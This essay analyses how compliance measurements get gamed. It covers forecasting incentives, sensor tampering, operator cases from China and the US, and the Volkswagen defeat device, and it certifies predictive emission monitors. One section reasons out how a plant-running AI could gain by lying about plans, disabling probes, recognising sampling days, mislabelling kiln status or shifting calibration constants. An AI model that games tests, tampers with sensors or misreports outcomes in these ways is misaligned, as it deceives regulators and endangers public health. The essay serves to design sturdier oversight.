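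Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each aeration plan, since the risk under a given plan need not depend on the forecast. But the AI can then lie about the plan it doesn't want the manager to choose. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of meeting the limit and plan B has a 25% chance. If the AI reports both truthfully, the manager picks A and the AI's expected score is 0.75. If the AI reports 20% for A, the manager picks B and the expected score is about 0.81. Nobody tries plan A, so the false forecast is never checked against an outcome and can't lower the AI's score. Boeken and colleagues give a general version of this example and prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve the problem in every case.

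### Scoring an operator's account of its own conditions

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies a scoring rule to a different kind of statement. A company wants a certificate that its AI system fails in less than 5% of cases. It declares what mix of cases the system will meet, and an auditor tests 400 cases drawn from that mix. The company therefore gains by declaring too many easy cases. To discourage this, the regulator compares the declaration with the cases the system actually meets and charges a penalty of λ times the squared error.

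Suppose the AI at the works fails on 1% of dry days and 11% of wet days, and half the days are wet. Its true failure rate is 6%, and it has a 0.2% chance of getting a certificate if the operator declares the weather honestly. If the operator instead declares that 90% of days are dry, the failure rate in the audit falls to 2% and the chance of a certificate rises to about 89%. The false declaration adds 0.32λ to the expected penalty. If the certificate is worth V, the operator gains from lying unless λ is above about 2.8V.

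A larger penalty makes the lie smaller but generally can't eliminate it, because for very small lies the gain is proportional to the lie's size and the penalty is proportional to its square. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of case and a certificate worth 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Deployments where truth was the best declaration | Chance of certifying a system that was over the limit |
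|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

At λ = 10 the remaining lies did almost no harm, since truthful declarations also gave a 0.2% chance. But the simulation contained no real AI system or company, and the simulated company could only blend the truth with one favourable mix. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, because with λ = 10 and failure rates between 1% and 12%, it allows a company to hide up to 4.9 percentage points of failures, almost as much as the 5% limit.

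deVadoss also leaves two attacks unanswered. In one, the company controls how someone decides whether each case was a failure. If the AI's own ammonium estimate settles which days count as breaches, and the estimate runs low, the audit will certify the error.

In the other case, the system changes the conditions on which the regulator scores the company. The penalty includes the same deduction for unpredictability as the quadratic score. A truthful operator faces a penalty of 0.5λ if wet and dry days are equally common, but only about 0.02λ if 99% of days are all wet or all dry. At λ = 10, the difference is 4.8 times the value of the certificate. The operator of a sewage works can't control the weather, but could have the AI hand control to the staff whenever it rains. The declaration of mostly dry days would then be true, but the certificate would cover none of the difficult days.

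### Changing the sensor instead of the water

If the scoring relies on a probe in the outfall to detect breaches, the AI can score well without changing the ammonium. With the probe stuck at 3 milligrams per litre, it can forecast no breach every day and score 1, even with the blowers turned down.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this incentive for agents that learn to maximise a reward. It distinguishes between tampering with the program that calculates the reward and tampering with the information that reaches that program. In a toy example of the second kind, an agent earns reward for diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. It earns the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

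A causal diagram can show whether an agent might have an incentive to tamper with a sensor. The incentive can exist only if a path runs from the agent's actions through the sensor to its reward, so cutting that path removes the incentive. A path shows only that the incentive may exist, and the agent would still need the ability to tamper with the sensor.

They observe that an agent has some reason to keep a sensor accurate if that sensor both determines its reward and guides its actions, since a false reading would also mislead the agent. If a plant's AI controls the blowers using its own probes while a separate probe measures compliance, it can spoil the compliance probe and still have the readings it needs, so the separate probe helps only if the AI can't reach it.

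People may already have tampered with a sensor to win bets on a forecast. On 6 April 2026 a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures. According to Euronews (2026), the betting site Polymarket reportedly settled its Paris temperature bets on that one sensor, and a user who had bet on an unusually warm day made almost €30,000. After a second spike that month, France's weather agency filed a complaint of tampering (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*).

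Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the AI's belief about the condition instead of the latest reading. An AI that has disabled a probe would presumably still believe that the ammonium is high. This approach requires a reward program that can read the belief correctly, training that gives the AI no reason to alter how it forms beliefs, and observations that sometimes reveal the truth. An AI that had never seen an accurate ammonium reading would have no accurate belief to reward.

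### Rewarding the condition as well as the forecast

The simplest remedy for the near-certain breach is to pay for clean water too. Suppose the AI earns up to $1,000 a day for accuracy, and running the blowers hard costs $300 more than leaving them almost off. A bonus of more than about $306 for each day without a breach makes the 1% risk more profitable than the 99% risk. A $400 bonus would therefore be enough for an AI that can choose freely between the two. But with that bonus, an AI that can make only small changes still gains by raising the risk if it is already above 70%. Ignoring electricity costs, lowering the risk is profitable from every starting point only if the bonus is at least as large as the maximum payment for accuracy.

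Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for an adviser whose forecasts guide someone else's choice. Paying the adviser based on the outcome, plus a small amount for accuracy, leads to honest forecasts for the chosen action and to the best choice. The accuracy payment has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. This suits a choice between two very different plans, but neighbouring settings of an air valve differ so little in value that the accuracy payment would have to be almost zero.

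The bonus also makes a false reading more valuable, because a stuck probe now triggers both payments. I think this remedy is worth using only where the AI can't affect the measurement.

Another option is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues use repeated outcomes to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes are, then remove that from the score, so that an honest 30% forecast and an honest 99% forecast score the same on average. This removes the reward for causing a breach but gives no reason to prevent one. It also assumes that the repeated outcomes are independent, which may not hold if an AI can decide each day's result. Such an AI would score better by forecasting 50% every day and causing exactly five breaches in ten days than by allowing no breaches.

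### Separating the actor, the reporter and the measurement

The operator could instead use two systems, one that runs the blowers and is rewarded for the state of the water, and another that forecasts breaches and is rewarded for accuracy. The forecaster can't turn down the air, although its forecasts can still influence the staff. Separate rewards also fail if the two systems cooperate. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes a scheme that gives an adviser a share of the decision-maker's reward and pays other agents for forecasts. It works only if the adviser neither makes forecasts nor colludes with the forecasters. Two copies of the same model, both under the operator's control, may not meet that condition.

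Competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to steer decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring forecasters against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. A forecaster that makes the outcome easier to predict gains no advantage, because its rivals can predict it more easily too. In toy experiments, training models this way improved accuracy and eliminated manipulation they had already learned. The method is less promising if one of the forecasters also runs the plant, because it could beat its rivals by doing something they did not expect.

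Neither arrangement helps if the operator controls the reading that determines the score, so someone independent has to judge the outcomes. A system that recognises audit cases and behaves better on them can still mislead an independent judge. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes a sealed audit. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks a random set of future cases and publishes an encrypted commitment to the choice, which nobody can read or change. Afterwards the auditor judges those cases and reveals the list. In one calculation, a system had a true failure rate of 6%, above the limit of 5%. When it recognised every case in an ordinary audit and failed 60% less often on those cases, it was certified 74% of the time. With the sealed audit, it was certified 0.2% of the time.

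The guarantee holds only if the judge is independent and nothing reveals, while the system is working, which cases the auditor has picked. A van arriving to collect a sample would reveal which day was being checked. An automatic sampler that fills a bottle every day would not, provided the auditor chose in secret which bottles to analyse and neither the operator nor its AI could reach the bottles.

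## How operators obtain favourable readings

Even if nobody can tamper with an automatic sampler, an operator can change the water it samples. A food factory in Xinyu, in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, had a monitor at its outfall that sent readings of ammonia, phosphorus, nitrogen and organic waste to the regulator's online system. The city's environment bureau raided the factory in the early hours of 3 February 2026 and found production running normally, according to its account in 凤凰网's *新余公布一批生态环境执法典型案例* (2026). Someone had blocked the outfall pipe, and the trough from which the monitor drew its samples contained tap water. The factory's waste was leaving through another pipe that bypassed the monitor.

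The monitor itself may have been working correctly. It would probably have passed a calibration test, in which a technician gives the instrument a solution of known strength. Such a test starts after the point where the water was swapped. The Xinyu case was discovered because a member of the public complained through a city reporting platform. Officials then checked the factory's readings and found them abnormally low for that kind of industry. If the factory had let a little waste into the trough, the readings might have looked ordinary. Southern Water in England interfered differently at the same step, by arranging for some of its works to have no outflow to sample.

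### A kiln marked as banked

The same bureau also caught a brickworks, although its readings were accurate. On 23 March 2026, officials checking data remotely saw that the kiln's chimney had repeatedly exceeded its limits. The company had marked those periods as "banked", which means that the fire was damped down and the kiln was not producing. Regulators need labels like this because an idle kiln can give strange readings when nothing is wrong.

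The monitor also recorded the oxygen, temperature and flow of the gas in the chimney. A banked kiln, with its fire damped, should send out less gas, at a lower temperature and with more unused oxygen, but the readings did not fit this pattern. The officials made a surprise visit, compared the production records with the factory's camera footage and questioned the staff. They found that bricks had been coming out of the kiln throughout the "banked" periods.

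Officials caught the company because it had changed one entry and left three others that contradicted it. To make the label convincing, the company would have had to alter all three consistently, along with the production records and video. Officials could compare the entries only because the regulator's system received the supporting measurements. With only the pollutant figures and the label, they would have had no reason to visit.

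### A constant ten times too large

At a chemical plant in Zibo, in Shandong province, the favourable reading came from the calculation. Regulators usually don't compare the raw concentration in a chimney with the limit, because an operator could lower it by blowing in fresh air, which dilutes the pollution without reducing it. The software therefore corrects for dilution. Air is about 21% oxygen and burning uses it up, so the oxygen left in the chimney gas shows how much surplus air came through. Chinese rules express this as an excess-air coefficient,

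α = 21 / (21 − oxygen in %).

The corrected concentration is the measured concentration multiplied by the actual α and divided by a standard α. For gas boilers in Shandong, the reference oxygen level is 3.5%, so the standard α is 21 / 17.5, or 1.2. Suppose a boiler's monitor measures 30 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre at 5% oxygen. The actual α is then 21 / 16, or about 1.31, and the corrected concentration is 32.8 milligrams per cubic metre.

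Readings from an idle kiln also need a label, because the correction grows rapidly as the oxygen approaches 21% and the formula's denominator approaches zero. At 20% oxygen, the gas boiler's correction would multiply the measured concentration by 17.5, so a trace of pollution could look like a serious breach.

According to the penalty decision, printed in full in 半岛网's *在线监测数据失真 淄博临淄聚发化工有限公司被淄博市生态环境局罚款 2 万元* (2026), inspectors found on 22 May 2026 that the reference oxygen was set to 12% instead of 3.5%. They recalculated the nitrogen oxide readings from three moments earlier that month and found that each original reading was 90.01% too low. The incorrect oxygen setting would not produce an error that large.

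| Setting in the software | Corrected reading in the example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard α of 1.2 (reference oxygen 3.5%) | 32.8 mg | none |
| Reference oxygen of 12% | 16.9 mg | −49% |
| Standard α of 12 | 3.3 mg | −90% |

The decision's list of evidence supports the last row, because it includes photographs of the data logger showing an "excess air coefficient" of 12. So the decision probably misdescribes the setting, and somebody probably entered 12 instead of 1.2, perhaps by leaving out the decimal point. With that setting, the boiler could have emitted almost ten times its limit while the record showed compliance.

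The inspectors also found that a coefficient used to calculate the gas flow was set to 1, although the commissioning test had given 1.09. This made the calculated flow, and therefore the reported total emissions, about 8% too low. Both errors favoured the company, as one would expect if it was cheating, but also if nobody there looked for errors that made the readings better.

The inspectors had come because the environment ministry had sent an alert about high levels of volatile organic compounds in the area, which are unrelated to the nitrogen oxide setting. Nobody had been looking for either error. The contractor that maintained the monitor had produced a routine comparison report without checking the logger's settings against the commissioning test. According to the decision, the company had failed to follow monitoring standards when it installed the equipment and had it approved, so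 the readings may have been wrong for a long time.

The authority fined the company 20,000 yuan, roughly $3,000, for breaching monitoring rules in a way that distorted the data. This was the lowest fine the law allowed. The company was small, had no other recorded violation in two years, and had cooperated with the investigation. The authority did not accuse it of forgery.

### When a false reading becomes a crime

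The Xinyu bureau sent both of its cases to the police, who were still investigating when it published its account in August 2026. It relied on a judicial interpretation, a document in which China's highest court and chief prosecutors tell lower courts how to apply a statute. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026), an amendment in force since 30 March 2026 clarifies that both companies and their staff can be liable for tampering with automatic monitoring data. The amendment also adds total phosphorus, total nitrogen, particulate matter and volatile organic compounds to the pollutants covered.

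The rule applies to sites under the strictest class of discharge permit. If their staff falsify automatic monitoring data or interfere with the monitor, and the site discharges a listed pollutant, that counts as "seriously polluting the environment", a crime that carries up to three years in prison in its basic form. The full text, published by China's Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026), sets quantities for many other offences on the same list. Illegal dumping of hazardous waste counts from three tonnes, and a discharge containing lead or mercury counts when it exceeds the limit more than threefold. The tampering clause sets no quantity, so prosecutors don't have to work out how much pollution a false record concealed, which would often be impossible because the false record may be the only one.

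Courts may still give a lighter sentence to an offender who repairs the environmental damage, and an obviously minor case with little harm is not a crime. It is not yet clear whether a court will agree with the bureau that the brickworks' false "banked" label counts as tampering with monitoring data, even though the company did not alter the pollutant readings.

In China, the penalty F in the reporting inequality is now far higher for a deliberate falsehood than for a careless one. A small company is fined 20,000 yuan for a wrong constant, while someone may go to prison for a trough of tap water. This is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it also means that a manager who wants a good reading is much safer using a method that looks like a mistake. A wrong setting in a data logger looks more like one than a blocked pipe does. Managers can also leave the falsifying to hired laboratories,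 which 最高人民法院 (2026) and four other authorities targeted in a September 2026 notice.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official tests and changed how the engine ran, so the cars emitted little during those tests. Volkswagen falsified neither the sample nor the calculation.

Laboratories test a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed, public schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The EPA's September 2015 notice of violation described software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether a car was following the schedule. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it made them less effective, and emissions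 of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit, depending on the car and the kind of driving.

The discovery came from measurements outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013, using portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed at or below it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers tested them on rollers in the laboratory.

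Road tests are much less repeatable than laboratory tests because hills, traffic and cold weather all affect emissions. A manufacturer could plausibly have blamed these conditions for a car that emitted 50% more than its limit. It was much harder to explain why a car that passed in the laboratory emitted 20 times its limit on the road. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

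### Cleaner air on measuring days

A polluter can recognise a test without software if the regulator publishes the dates. Each year the EPA publishes the next year's measurement dates for part of the network that measures particles in outdoor air. Many of the network's monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to take to a laboratory, so the EPA lets some sites measure only one day in six. At 1993 prices, this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, so the results should represent the whole year.

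Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution above 1,193 sites in 563 counties on measuring days and on the other five days. The satellite data provide estimates of the particles in the air based on how they scatter and absorb sunlight, and the satellite passes over whether or not the filters are running. Satellite-estimated pollution was 1.6% lower on measuring days, roughly the usual difference between weekends and weekdays, and was level across the other five days.

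It is hard to think of a natural cause that would lower pollution on the same day of every six-day cycle. Zou also looked for the difference where nobody had a reason to create it. It did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limits attached. At 490 sites that eventually stopped measuring, the difference was about 2.1% while the monitor worked and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the former measuring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution for the test rather than moving it to the days before and after.

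The difference varied with the previous month's pollution. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in that month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, which was the annual limit, and was close to zero after a month of clean air. A 7% difference can change whether a county meets the limit. If the true average were 16 micrograms and the filters recorded 7% less, the official average would be 14.9. This example assumes that the percentage is the same at ground level as in the whole column of air that the satellite measures, which Zou's data cannot confirm. The satellite also measures only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning.

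The satellite also can't show who cut the pollution. A single factory has little reason to cut its own, since the EPA judges the whole county and other polluters would share the benefit. Zou suspects that local governments help coordinate the cuts. They forecast air quality, see last month's readings, and face expensive new obligations if the county fails. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a measuring day. This adds only about 100 warnings, and some of them may have helped people, but a warning on an equally dirty day with no measurement would have protected people's lungs just as well.

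More frequent measurement seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the difference was less than 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found a response at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor. The EPA could also have chosen the days at random and kept them secret, though this would have added some administrative work.

### Monitors that stop when the air gets worse

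An operator who can switch a monitor off can measure selectively, even if the monitor is supposed to run every day. American state and local governments run the monitors used to determine whether their own areas meet federal limits. The EPA generally expects each monitor to produce at least 75% of its scheduled data in a quarter, and leaves the missing days out when it calculates averages.

A monitor can miss the most polluted days and still meet the rule on data capture. Suppose the air contains 13 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on 80 days of a 90-day quarter and 35 on the other ten. The true average is 15.4, which is above the old limit of 15. If the monitor is off on the ten bad days, the reported average is 13. The monitor has still captured 89% of its data, well above what the rule requires.

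*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) opens with the case of a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge for political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the ten years since it was installed. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction. Zou told Resources magazine that other devices on the same roof seem to have kept working. But the gap began three days before the lanes closed, so a deliberate shutdown would have required someone at the monitoring agency to know of the plan.

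One gap could be a coincidence, so Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record over several years. They used the local government's air-quality alerts to identify days when officials expected bad air. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. In the weeks around 21 alerts, this share fell by about 10 percentage points, and on the day of the alert and the day before, it fell by almost 29 points. To find out how often chance would produce such a drop, they picked 21 alert dates at random and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a drop as large.

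They then applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. The typical monitor showed no change around alerts, but 159 monitors, or about 11.7%, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 68 would have passed by chance alone, so many of the 159 were probably flagged by chance, and a flag does not establish wrongdoing at any one monitor. The excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts, and hardly any gained data.

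Other evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely for the group as a whole. Sixty percent of the flagged monitors are in 14 metropolitan areas. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors around Phoenix, but very few around Chicago or Philadelphia, which also have many monitors. Among monitors in the same state, those in counties that had already failed a federal limit were 64% more likely to be flagged. Mu and colleagues estimated the pollution on the missing days from neighbouring monitors and from a model that used satellite data. At the flagged fine-particle monitors, they estimated that about 23% of the missing days would have been above 15 micrograms, and that the missing days were dirtier than the recorded ones. There was no such difference at the other monitors.

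Two EPA specialists who were shown Mu and colleagues' findings suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. This would be well meant, and it would explain why the gaps often start before the alert. But the monitors then missed the pollution they were supposedly being prepared for. High pollution is also unlikely to have broken the monitors, because approved fine-particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms and more than 99% of the readings were below 100.

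Whatever the motive, the record understates the pollution. Mu and colleagues estimate that each flagged monitor leads to 7.6 more deaths a year, because counties that would have exceeded the limit avoid having to clean up their air. The estimate depends on many assumptions about how one more day of high pollution affects a county's compliance status, air quality and death rate, so it is only a rough indication that the gaps in the record matter.

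### Making gaps expensive

The EPA treats gaps in monitoring data differently at power plants. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, and a continuous emission monitor in the chimney measures the emissions. If the monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap using a missing-data substitution rule, which becomes harsher as the monitor's record gets worse. The rule is set out in Part 75 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

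Suppose a coal plant emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour at its usual concentration of 200 parts per million. Over the last 720 hours with valid data, the concentration was below 240 90% of the time and below 260 95% of the time, and it peaked at 400. The highest concentration the plant could produce is 1,000. The monitor then fails for 30 hours, during which the plant emits 30 tons as usual.

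| Valid data over the past year of operation | What the plant must record for each missing hour | Tons recorded for the 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | For gaps up to 24 hours, the average of the hours before and after; for longer gaps, the 90th percentile of the last 720 hours if that is higher | 36 |
| 90% to 95% | For gaps up to 8 hours, the same average; for longer gaps, the 95th percentile if that is higher | 39 |
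| 80% to 90% | The highest value in the last 720 hours | 60 |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce | 150 |

A plant with a good record pays for six tons that it did not emit, while a plant with a very poor one pays for 120, so neglecting the monitor soon costs more than repairing it. Mu and colleagues report that the monitors captured about 99.4% of the data from 2015 to 2019, which leaves a gap of about 53 hours a year for a plant that runs all year. The substitution rule may not be the only reason for this, since the plants use automatic instruments that need less handling than a paper filter. But the rule removes the incentive to switch a monitor off, which the 75% rule for outdoor air does not.

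The rule is weakest for short gaps at plants with good records. Suppose the equipment that removes sulphur breaks down for six hours, the concentration rises to 600, and the plant emits 18 tons. If the monitor happens to be off for exactly those hours, the plant fills the gap with the average of the hours before and after, which is 200, and records six tons. A plant could lose 438 hours a year this way and still have 95% of its data. The regulations therefore require the plant to keep records showing that its pollution controls were working during the gap. Without those records, it has to use the highest possible concentration, and the same six hours count as 30 tons.

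Applying this to outdoor air would be harder. Nobody buys allowances for a county's air, and if a power cut stopped a monitor, recording the worst value of the last month could push the county over the limit. Mu and colleagues suggest estimating the missing values and using the estimates either to fill the gaps or to trigger an investigation. An average of monitors within 20 miles explained 81% of the variation in fine particles on days with data, but it was available for only 39% of the missing days. The satellite-based model covers all the missing days but is harder for outsiders to check. Either estimate would remove most of what an agency gains from a gap, without penalizing the agency for it.

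Substituting values for missing readings also does not correct false ones, and may encourage them. An operator whose probe has failed can report the gap and accept the penalty, or avoid it by leaving the probe stuck on its last good reading. At the Xinyu food factory, the monitor measured tap water continuously, so there were no missing readings to replace.

### What an AI could arrive at without an instruction to cheat

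People chose most of these methods, or at least failed to correct a setting that suited them. An AI that runs a plant might produce some of the same results because its training rewards good readings and low costs. What follows is inference from the cases above, since none of the operators in them is known to have had an AI that did this.

The easiest method to learn is probably to behave better on days when measurements are taken. Suppose that at the invented sewage works, running the blowers hard costs $300 a day, and running them gently causes a breach. The AI loses the equivalent of $10,000 in reward if a sample records the breach, and the regulator samples one day in six. If the sampling day is random, the AI would lose an average of $1,667 a day by running the blowers gently, so it runs them hard every day. If it can predict the day, it runs them hard only then and saves $1,500 every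 six days. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but this AI would need only a signal that tends to precede a sample, such as an entry in the plant's calendar. The plant's engineers might see only that the AI saves electricity and that samples rarely show a breach.

Labels are almost as easy to manipulate. A plant's AI may well record whether the kiln is producing, starting up or banked. If high readings under one label carry no penalty, choosing that label is cheaper than cutting emissions. The AI would probably begin with doubtful cases, such as a slowly cooling kiln, where a person might choose the same label. Each choice that avoids a penalty makes the next one more likely, and the AI could end up labelling a kiln as banked while it is still producing bricks.

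Operators can also exploit the timing of maintenance. A monitor needs regular cleaning and calibration. If an AI schedules this work and is penalised for recorded breaches, it will tend to take the monitor offline when it expects bad readings. The log would accurately show necessary maintenance at the proper intervals, but it would omit the reason for the timing. EPA officials gave a similar explanation, necessary maintenance, for the gaps that Mu and colleagues had found.

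An AI would need the more unusual power to change constants in the data logger to copy what the Zibo plant did, and a tenfold error should stand out to anyone who looks. Small changes are more plausible. An AI that keeps a monitor calibrated often has several defensible values to choose from, and a flow coefficient of 1 instead of 1.09 could pass for one of them. If the AI gains from lower readings, a long series of such choices will gradually push the readings down.

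An AI could get a result like the Xinyu factory's without anyone blocking a pipe or laying a bypass. Many probes in dirty water have an automatic rinse to keep them clean, and for a short time afterwards the probe may be measuring rinse water. An AI that controls the rinse could learn to run it just before the system records a value. The reading would be low for the same reason as in Xinyu, even though every valve had worked as designed.

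An operator can prevent much of this, if it wants to, by not letting the AI control the sampling calendar, the status labels or the rinse. If it doesn't, the result may be hard to prosecute. China's tampering clause is aimed at people who falsify data or interfere with a monitor, so a prosecutor would have to find someone who had decided to do so. There might be no such person at a plant where an AI had gradually begun mislabelling its kiln. The regulator might then be able to impose only a fine for distorted data, like the one the Zibo company received, unless it could show that the managers had noticed the pattern and let it continue.

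## Software that estimates emissions instead of measuring them

At the invented sewage works, the AI's ammonium estimate goes straight into the compliance report. Regulators already accept a similar arrangement for gas turbines and boilers. Operators report emissions estimated by a predictive emission monitor, which is software, often a neural network, that uses process data such as fuel flow and temperature. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Continuous Demonstration of Compliance*, for example, power plants around Houston may use either a measuring instrument or a predictive monitor for nitrogen oxides.

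Si, Tarnoczi and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Predictive Emissions Monitoring System Using Open Source Machine Learning Library*, trace predictive emissions monitoring to an equation for three gas turbines, published in 1975. The first predictive monitor with regulatory approval followed in 1993, on a boiler in Arkansas. The main attraction is price. According to figures that Si and colleagues cite, a predictive monitor costs about half as much to buy as a continuous measuring instrument, and 10–20% as much to run. EPA approved predictive monitors for 26 generating units under its power-plant monitoring rules between 2001 and 2018. One supplier told Si and colleagues of more than 300 others in the United States, some used only as backups.

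### Training the model

Training the software requires process data and chimney measurements from the same hours, so the operator needs a measuring instrument at the start. The operator can remove the instrument once the regulator has approved the software.

Si and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate nitrogen oxide emissions from a gas-fired cogeneration unit at an oil facility in Canada. The unit generates electricity with a gas turbine and makes steam from the hot exhaust. They averaged two years of readings from 149 sensor channels by the hour and paired them with the hourly nitrogen oxide figures from the operator's compliance reports. After removing duplicates and channels that added little, they kept eight inputs: power output, fuel flow, fuel temperature, exhaust temperature, exhaust oxygen, exhaust heat balance, turbine speed and the temperature of the air entering the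 compressor.

They also removed hours when the unit was down, when a sensor gave impossible readings, or when the measuring instrument had failed and the report contained substitute values. That left 12,086 hours for training and 3,020 for testing. On the test hours, the network they judged best was wrong by an average of 0.6 kilograms an hour, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the measurements. The estimated total was within 0.14% of the measured total because the hourly errors mostly cancelled out. The estimates are therefore good enough for an annual total but less reassuring for an hourly limit.

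These results probably overstate the software's accuracy. Si and colleagues shuffled the hours before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test hour at 2 p.m. could have training hours at 1 p.m. and 3 p.m. on the same day. A monitor in daily use has to estimate emissions for months that were not in its training data. Si and colleagues also initially left out partial hours, such as those when the unit was starting up or shutting down. When they put these back, all nine networks predicted negative emissions. The operator was still using its measuring instrument for compliance, so the estimates did not affect an official record.

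A model that works on one machine may fail on another of the same type. Si and colleagues describe a model that met EPA's draft requirements at one Taiwanese power station but did not work on a unit of the same size and type at another. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, a fleet of 57 turbines with emissions measurements from only one. The software therefore gives each prediction a trust score and flags inputs outside the range it was trained on. On the measured turbine, the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence had errors about a third as large as the average. It is not yet known whether the scores are as informative on the other 56.

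### What a monitor has to pass

EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out the tests for predictive monitors in most types of American plants. The software should normally have at least three inputs. The operator must define a minimum and maximum for each input, and these ranges are called the operating envelope. Estimates made from inputs outside the envelope can't be used to show compliance. The software's training must finish before the certification tests begin.

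In those tests, a team measures the chimney gas by an approved reference method while the software makes its estimates. They do this at low load (at most half the maximum), at an intermediate load, and at high load (at least 80%). A monitor that has to show continual compliance with a limit needs nine runs at each load. One that only reports excess emissions needs three. The main result at each load is the relative accuracy:

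relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + confidence coefficient) ÷ mean reference value.

The confidence coefficient allows for the small number of runs. It is the standard deviation of the differences, divided by the square root of the number of runs and multiplied by a value from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs).

Suppose the reference measurements average 50 parts per million (ppm) over nine runs, the estimates are 3 ppm too low on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.6 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 2.6 / 3, or about 2.0. The relative accuracy is (3 + 2) / 50, or 10%. A lower percentage is better, despite the name, and the limit for emissions between 10 and 100 ppm is 20%, so this monitor passes. Above 100 ppm the limit is 10%, and below 10 ppm the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm.

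The test is easier for plants whose emissions average less than half the legal limit, because the operator divides the error by that limit instead of by the measured average. With a legal limit of 125 ppm, the same errors would give a relative accuracy of 4%.

Monitors for continual compliance face three further tests, and each leaves something out.

| Test | Requirement | An error it would miss |
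|---|---|---|
| Bias | If the estimates at intermediate load are too low by more than the confidence coefficient, the operator must scale up later estimates | Estimates that are too low only at low or high load |
| F test | At each load, the estimates must not vary significantly more than the measurements | Estimates that are too smooth and miss the peaks |
| Correlation | The correlation over all the runs must be at least 0.8 | Estimates that are always half the true value |

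The monitor in the example fails the bias test if those runs were at intermediate load, because 3 is more than 2.0. It can still be certified, but the operator has to multiply its estimates by 50/47, or about 1.06.

Each test catches many of the errors that the others miss. For instance, estimates that are always half the true value would fail on relative accuracy. But suppose the estimates are unbiased at intermediate load and average 42 ppm at low load, where the true figure is 50 ppm. With a confidence coefficient of 1.5, the relative accuracy at low load is 19%, which passes. The operator could report emissions 16% too low whenever the plant ran at low load, without breaking any rule.

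The whole certification can also take only about nine and a half hours, because each of the 27 runs can be as short as 21 minutes. By contrast, power plants in EPA's trading programmes have to compare the software with a measuring instrument for at least 720 operating hours. EPA explained in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) that such a long comparison would make predictive monitors uneconomic for everyone else.

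EPA's *Request for Approval of Alternative Monitoring Systems for Units G1 through G7* (2012) gives results from the longer comparison for seven gas turbines at the Harry L. Oswald power station in Arkansas. The estimates had correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 with the measurements, and relative accuracies between 1.4% and 3.2%. Predictive monitors can work well on turbines that burn a single fuel, at least for the couple of months that most of these comparisons lasted.

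### Sensor checks, audits and retraining

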